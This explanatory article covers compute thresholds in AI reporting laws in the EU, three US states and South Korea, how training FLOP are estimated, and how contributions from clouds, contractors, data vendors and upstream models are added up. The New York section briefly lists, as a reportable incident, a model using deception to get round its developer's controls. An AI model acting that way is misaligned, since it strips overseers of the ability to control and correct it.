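# Compute and data thresholds in AI reporting rules, and how they add up contributions from several suppliers

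## What do compute thresholds measure, and why does it matter who does the adding?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation set in an AI law or regulation. Developers can lawfully train a model with more computation than that, but they then take on extra duties, usually starting with a report to a public authority. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a United States executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26.

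A compute threshold applies to one model, but the computation that goes into that model is often done by several companies, on machines with different owners. Some of it may have been done earlier by another developer, to train a model that this one builds on. A threshold is therefore incomplete until the law also specifies which computation counts and who has to add it up.

### Some terms

In AI, "compute" means calculation treated as a resource. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP, an amount of work, is easily confused with FLOP per second, a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an early defence of such rules, illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would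 perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU line.

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Fine-tuning is a shorter period of further training on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

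Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher or parent).

### Two ways of estimating the total

Developers do not count operations one by one. They estimate them, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods, either of which will do if the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. One works from the design of the model:

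C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

If a hypothetical company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 60 per cent of the EU threshold. If the company doubles the amount of text without changing the model's size, the compute rises to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the company has to report it.

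The other method works from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U the utilisation, the share of that peak they actually reach. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent. If the invented company uses 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation, its 6 × 10^24 FLOP will take a little over 17 days.

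The design formula suits models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, but it gives the wrong total when most of the work lies outside the ordinary training step. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11. The machine formula counts all of that work if the developer can see the records of the hardware it ran on, but it cannot then separate the work that a law counts from the work that the law excludes.

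### Why lawmakers chose compute

The machine formula also explains much of compute's appeal to lawmakers. Anyone who knows how many chips ran and for how long can apply it without seeing the training data or the model's design, so a cloud company could check a developer's figure without learning trade secrets. Heim and Koessler list this among compute's main advantages over other measures. Another advantage is that firms plan large training runs carefully and can work out the total beforehand, whereas a test of what a model can do has to wait until the model exists. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be sure enough of the total about one to three weeks before pre-training starts.

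A high compute threshold also spares universities and small firms, because training runs above it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. The European Commission also favours compute because it combines the size of the model and the quantity of its training data in one number, so the law needs one threshold instead of two.

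Compute thresholds matter only because compute is related to what a model can do. This relationship rests on scaling laws, which are observed regularities. As training compute rises, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. Legislators care about risk, which tends to rise with capability. Because each of these links is loose, Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

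### The main objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks compute is too crude a measure for a fixed threshold. Better data, training methods and model designs keep raising the capability a developer gets from each FLOP, so a threshold that picks out the dangerous models this year will soon pick out the wrong ones. Hooker points to a public leaderboard on which the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer went from an average score of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent within two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, still describes this problem as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

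The leaderboard figures are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because they sort models by parameters, while the thresholds are measured in FLOP. A small model can take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough text. In the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared it with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained about a third of the differences in score across the whole set, but 80 to 90 per cent among the top scorers. Over the same period, methods that spread through the whole industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor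 of 7.5. For one modest score, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach it needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start.

So the objection holds against a law meant to catch every model above some fixed level of ability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling while the threshold stays the same. It is much weaker against a law meant to find the most advanced models of the day, which is the aim the defenders state. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be an "initial filter" that selects models for a closer look, with tests of the model itself determining what its developer must then do. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats it as a trigger for scrutiny, and Erben and colleagues would aim it at the top 10 to 20 models. A filter still misses models that fall below the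 threshold. In the EU, the European Commission can partly address this by designating such a model as one with systemic risk.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Having so many models above the threshold would be a reason to raise it, although efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

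### Reinforcement learning and inference

The study of the 809 models ends in March 2025, and developers have since been changing how they allocate compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to it. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pre-training, largely to improve its reasoning. They said they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier. A count of pre-training alone would have missed that share of R1's compute. R1 is only one model, though, and they found no other maker of reasoning models that had published comparable detail, so the usual share at the largest laboratories is unknown.

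Inference-time compute, the compute used to run a finished model, is a harder problem. A developer can often get better answers by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include inference compute because it can substitute for training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU, US and UK regimes all leave it out, and suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference at inference. These figures are illustrative, but it is hardly disputed that inference can replace some training. A reporting rule can't easily account for this, because how much inference a model gets depends on what its users do after release, long after the report is due. Ansari's position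 is close to that of the threshold's defenders, keeping the training threshold as a first screen and asking for other controls on deployment.

### Who holds which part of the count

Everything so far assumes that someone knows the total. A developer may own one cluster of chips, rent more from two clouds, hire a contractor for part of the training and buy data from a vendor. It may also start from a model someone else built. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists purchases, queries to outside systems, outsourced work, partnerships and free open resources as the ways outside compute enters a project.

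| Supplier | What it contributes | What it can know | What it usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cluster | Training runs in house | Chips, hours, model design | Compute behind purchased data and closed models |
| Cloud provider | Rented chips | Chips and hours on its own site, rough type of job | Work on other clouds or on the customer's machines |
| Reseller | Capacity bought from a cloud and rented on | Its customer and the hours sold | What the rest of the project uses |
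| Contractor | A training step, testing or data work | Its own task | The size of the whole |
| Data vendor | Text from people or from a model | How it made the text | Which model the text will train |
| Upstream developer | A base model, a teacher, or answers to paid queries | Its own training compute | What others build with it |

This most weakens the outside check that made compute attractive. Cloud companies could estimate the size of a customer's run from their billing and performance records, but Erben and colleagues note that a determined developer could split the job between several of them, leaving each with records of only a fragment. Resellers make the check harder still, because the company that runs the data centre may know only the reseller as its customer.

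Data poses a different problem because the compute needed to produce it depends on its source. As Casper and colleagues point out, human-written text costs a lot of money but takes no compute. Model-generated text is cheap but takes a great deal of compute, and a buyer may have trouble telling which kind it has received. When a developer pays to query a closed model, it often can't find out how much compute went into the answers, so Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the amount from market prices.

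When a developer builds on another developer's model, the compute already used to train that model can exceed all these other contributions. Hooker observes that developers often release a model between training stages and that others then continue training it. Erben and colleagues trace one case, Tülu 405B from the research institute AllenAI. In one late stage, a pool of outside models and an earlier version of Tülu answered a set of prompts, another model in the same class as OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and AllenAI trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. That training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model that Tülu was built from.

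Suppose the invented company does the first 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training on its own cluster, then rents a cloud to train on 4 trillion more tokens, which adds 2.4 × 10^24. A contractor uses another developer's 400-billion-parameter model to generate 2.5 trillion tokens of training text. Generating text requires only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold, although no participant reached it alone.

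Whether anyone has to report depends on which compute the law counts. If it counts only the work that changed the new model's parameters, the total is 8.4 × 10^24 and no one has to report. Adding the compute for the contractor's text brings the total over the threshold. If the law also counted the training of the 400-billion-parameter model (3.6 × 10^25, assuming 15 trillion tokens), the total would be more than four times the threshold. The European Commission excludes the training of a distillation teacher, while Casper and colleagues would include it unless the teacher was openly available.

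The law also has to specify whose shares count and who adds them up. If each participant compares only its own share with the threshold, none of them reports. If the developer must add up the shares, it can easily get a figure from the cloud provider and can require one from the contractor in their contract. But the upstream supplier of a closed model may refuse to provide one.

A rule that ignored any contribution below a fifth of the total would exclude the contractor's work, at 19 per cent, and put this model back under the threshold. It would also spare developers from collecting figures for jobs as small as Tülu's preference training, which could not have changed the total by even 0.01 per cent.

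## Which thresholds are in force, and who has to report?

With a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, the invented company would have to report in the European Union but not in California or South Korea, where the threshold is ten times as high. New York and Illinois will also apply the higher threshold from January 2027.

The laws also differ in what a developer has to do after crossing the threshold. In the EU, it must tell the European Commission and give its estimate of the compute. California's law, which the other two states largely copied, doesn't require an estimate. A company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" under that law and must publish information about its models and report dangerous incidents. South Korea requires developers to report the safety measures they have taken.

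| Law | Threshold | Who reports | What, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | More than 10^25 FLOP for one model | The model's provider, whatever its size | Compute estimate and method, to the European Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows it will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
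| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations for one model; further duties above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers; large ones report more | Safety incidents and, from large developers, risk summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Safety incidents, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
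| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Safety incidents, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General; risk summaries, to the agency | Incidents: 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus tests of technology and risk | The developer of the system | Results of safety measures, to the Ministry of Science and ICT | Set by ministry notice | KRW 30 million, for defying a correction order |

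### The European Union

EU rules use two compute figures. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning able to do a wide range of tasks. The Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The provider of such a model does not have to notify anyone, but it must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty.

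The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. By the design formula, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had put a lower figure to public consultation, but raised it after concluding that several of its smaller example models were research projects by universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the Act should cover. The figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can be.

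The higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

Article 52, as it stood on 27 July 2026 and as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission interprets the second condition strictly, expecting developers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. If a developer is sure of the total one to three weeks before that run, as Erben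 and colleagues expected, a notice sent on the last permitted day would arrive between a week before the run starts and a week after. If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer has to keep counting during training and after release, because later work on the model can still take the total over the threshold.

The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. These details come from the guidelines, which are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

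A provider can dispute the classification in the same notice by arguing that its model does not present systemic risk. The most obvious evidence is benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view they manage a risk that the model still poses. This procedure is likely to matter more with time, because the Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability. As the best models improve, more of the providers above 10^25 should have a plausible case for release from the duties.

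If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider. The duties apply from the date the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In that case, the duties begin when the provider is told of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

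Both figures appear to be unchanged. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but does not seem to have done so. The EU did amend the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 as the current indicator. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025, so the 2026 date is more likely a mistake than a reference to a revised version.

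Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No list seems to have appeared yet, so outsiders cannot check who has reported.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some older models above 10^25 FLOP are still in a transition period.

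Within a month the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mondaq mentions no request about an unreported compute total. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

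It is harder for the Commission to find a model whose provider has not reported it, because outsiders can only estimate how much compute went into a finished model. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel through which companies building on a model can report its provider. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports enforcement, and its alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model.

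### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis describes a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered one also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. One of Newsom's objections was that the threshold left out smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

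A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 figure. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the new law as a move away from direct rules on how developers operate and towards transparency and reporting. That may explain why Newsom accepted a threshold he had criticised, since a mistake in a reporting threshold harms developers much less than a mistake in one that restricts what they can build.

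SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers can do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the law doesn't cover a specialised model for weather or proteins, however much compute it took. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a company becomes a frontier developer when it has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

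Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statute (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy) counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally, normally every three months. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

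According to the California Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, the legislature narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York's law is nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition, Davis Polk notes, that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. Under the plan Jones Walker described at that point, a frontier model still had to have cost more than $100 million in compute. The final definition, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, has only the 10^26 test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the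 $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and later ones $3 million each.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out what counts as a safety incident. Incidents include a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control over a model resulting in death or injury. They also include a model using deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These definitions don't depend on compute. The compute threshold only determines which developers must report, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duty to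 report the same incident.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the bill's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. Its main addition, similar to a requirement California had dropped, is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this requirement will begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains, and the agency also receives summaries of the risks from internal use.

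A developer can fall under one of these state laws without being based in the state. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it is enough that users there can access the developer's model, and in practice this covers every major developer in the world.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree have applied since 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the decree designates systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total as "high-performance AI". The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for accidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

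According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system falls under these duties only if it meets several criteria at once, including passing the compute threshold and representing the state of the art. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes risk-based criteria in the ministry's draft notice. The Korean test is therefore narrower than the EU's, which covers any model above the threshold unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the duties will probably apply to only a very limited set of models.

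ZwillGen and Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* both wrongly give the decree's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*. No existing data centre comes near that speed, and the threshold is a "cumulative" amount, which can only be a total.

IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* puts the maximum fine at only 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The offences it lists include defying an order from the minister to stop or correct a violation, so a developer that neglected its safety duties would normally be fined only if it ignored such an order. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

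### Other thresholds, and Congress

Since January 2025 the US Treasury has also required American investors to notify it of certain investments in Chinese companies that are developing an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations. It prohibits the investment above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 if the system is trained mainly on biological sequence data. Investors don't control the company and usually have to find out how much compute the system will use before training is finished, so they have to rely on what the company tells them.

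In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed the federal order that first set a 10^26 reporting threshold. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024 but never completed them. A later executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, and Crowell & Moring note that it contains no compute figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

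Congress could set a national threshold or override the state ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set a national threshold. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and those who did not would pay at least $1 million a day. The Trump administration prefers to override the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three state laws stand unless Congress or a court removes them. According to Davis Polk, New York's new office can accept compliance with federal rules in place of the state's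 own standard for reporting incidents.

### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Both numbers date from late 2023, when the most capable model available was OpenAI's GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Biden order's threshold of 10^26 was higher than the training compute of any model then publicly known, so it applied only to the next generation. The EU's negotiators wanted to include the leading models of the day. When they reached agreement that December, the Commission said that the 10^25 threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

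One threshold is about half of GPT-4's compute and the other is about five times it. They are round numbers placed on either side of the best model of 2023, and neither came from evidence that models become dangerous at a particular amount of compute. A regulator using the same reasoning today would choose much larger numbers.

The American figure is still in use, although the federal order that introduced it is not. California used the figure in SB 1047 and then SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied California. The South Korean government cited the US standard, along with advances in technology, as its reason for choosing 10^26, although the federal order had been gone for a year when South Korea's decree took effect. Five governments agree on two numbers, but most of them borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence for those numbers than it might seem.

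Borrowing is practical, though, because a developer can use one estimate for four of the five laws, apart from differences in what each counts. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models now exceed the higher figure, 10^26, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### What a revenue test changes

The EU's test depends only on the model, whatever the size of its owner. This fits the purpose of finding risky models, but it can place the full set of duties on a small company. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which many start-ups could raise.

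The states' reporting duties depend first on the model's training compute and then on the company's revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and several billion from investors might train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In the EU, it must notify the Commission and meet every duty for models with systemic risk. In California, it must provide a transparency report and incident reports, but no safety framework or risk summaries. An established company with $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must also notify the Commission, but it has no duties under the three states' rules.

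The case for the revenue test is that companies with large sales can pay for safety frameworks and audits. The California legislature raised the threshold to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and a start-up's model may well be more capable than a large company's. Revenue is also a lagging measure. If a company's sales grow from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it does not become a large developer until January 2028, and by then it may have released several frontier models.

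The effect of SB 1047's cost test would have depended on the price of compute. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to pass the test's $100 million threshold. If the price fell by half, the effective threshold would double to nearly 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP without any change to the law. Since better methods also let developers do more with each FLOP, the law would have covered less and less of what it was meant to cover. A revenue test avoids this problem, and the compute threshold used with it stays at 10^26 FLOP whatever chips cost.

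The size of the company also determines how much the penalties matter. In the EU, the limit of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover exceeds the fixed limit of €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the same company would risk at most $1 million for each violation, and reputational damage from a public case would probably worry it more than the fine.

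The EU can correct a threshold's errors case by case, by accepting a provider's objection or by designating a model below the threshold. SB 53 allows neither. The state's Department of Technology can only review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass as a new law, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the definitions as subject to annual updates.

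## Which work goes into the total?

The invented company has to report in the EU only because the work of generating its contractor's text counts towards the total. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which operations developers should add up. The American states give much less detail.

### Two counts for two thresholds

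The European Commission uses "training compute" for two different amounts. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. Developers compare this amount with 10^23 FLOP, the indicator of a general-purpose model. To determine whether a model has systemic risk, they count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to its capabilities. This cumulative count comes from recital 111 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, which gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

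The two counts can differ a lot for a small model. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The start-up generated one trillion of those tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, which took another 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The cumulative count is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the narrow count is below 10^23, so the model does not meet the indicator for a general-purpose model.

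The Commission doesn't explain why it uses the narrow count at the lower threshold, but the reason is probably that developers can get this count from their own training records. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission says it wanted conditions that are simple to check, because so many developers have to check them.

The Commission thinks a complete list of what to count is impossible because training methods change quickly. It gives a general rule and some examples, and says that the list of exclusions may change. The table compares these with the advice in *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

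| Work | In the EU's cumulative count? | Commission's reason | In the Forum's count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes to capabilities | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples | The developer needed all the samples to select the best | Not addressed |
| Earlier training of parameters merged into the model or used as its starting point | Yes | None beyond the general rule | Yes, if the developer trains the combined model further |
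| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data | Not addressed |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | They only diagnose | Not addressed |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn | No, for discarded versions |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | None | Not addressed |
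| Training reward models and value functions, which score or predict results during reinforcement learning | No | None | Not addressed |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None beyond that purpose | No, because it adds no capability |

Both bodies count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Erben and colleagues explain that, at the same FLOP total, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

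### Synthetic data

In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The invented company's contractor kept everything it generated, which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had kept only one token in ten, producing the same amount of data would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold even without counting any training.

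A company that buys finished text may not know how much the seller threw away. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), the draft on which the guidelines are based, acknowledged this and let developers use reasonable estimates if they documented their method. The final guidelines allow estimates throughout, within a 30 per cent margin.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving most synthetic data out of the total. Under their test, a developer counts a piece of work if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself pass this test, because the positions would have lost much of their value for training any other model. A collection of generated questions and answers fails it, because any developer could train on them, as with text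 written by people. They also pointed to UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers. Its creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute, so nobody could give an accurate figure for the compute behind the dataset.

They concede, however, that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count, so the Commission had little freedom to follow their advice. Counting it also makes practical sense because, as the one-in-ten example shows, a developer can use more compute to generate and select text than to train on it. A count of training alone would then miss most of the compute used.

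The exemption for public data is less convincing. The draft did not distinguish between public and private data, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, lists the exemption among the final version's clarifications. The exemption makes sense for text collected from the web, where nobody can reliably separate human writing from chatbot output. But the wording also seems to cover data that a developer generated itself, once that data is public, even though the developer knows exactly which data it generated.

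If the contractor put its 2.5 trillion tokens online, the invented company's total would fall back to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have to report, although the model would be the same. Competitors could then train on the data too, which would deter many companies but matter less to one that already publishes its datasets.

### Merged and reused models

Developers sometimes build a model by averaging the parameters of several existing models, or start a new training run from existing parameters. In both cases, the European Commission includes the compute used to produce those parameters in the new model's total. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

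Erben and colleagues object that merging usually improves a model much less than the combined compute would suggest. They would count any shared base once and add the compute used to train each version separately. If the two models had started from the same base of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 7 × 10^24. The Commission doesn't say how to treat a shared base, but counting it once is the more natural reading, since the developer performed those operations only once.

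Mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token, raise a related problem because a developer can assemble one from models that it trained separately. The AI Office's draft explicitly counted the compute used to train all of them, whereas Erben and colleagues would count only that of the largest. Their method would keep a combination of ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each below the EU threshold, while the draft's would put the total at nine times the threshold. Erben and colleagues admit that their method could help a developer hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if this starts to happen.

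The Frontier Model Forum looks at whether the developer has trained the parts together. If a developer combines several models and trains the result further, the Forum treats them as one model and counts all the compute. A chatbot and a separate safety filter that checks its answers remain two models, each with its own total, even if users see them as one product.

### Experiments, tests and repeated calculations

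Before a large training run, a developer typically trains many smaller models to see which settings work. These experiments can take a lot of compute and probably improve the final model, but the Commission doesn't count them because they improve it only through what the researchers learn. Erben and colleagues compare them to the published research that every developer draws on. If a developer continues training one of the experimental models and releases the result, the earlier training does count, because it changed the final parameters.

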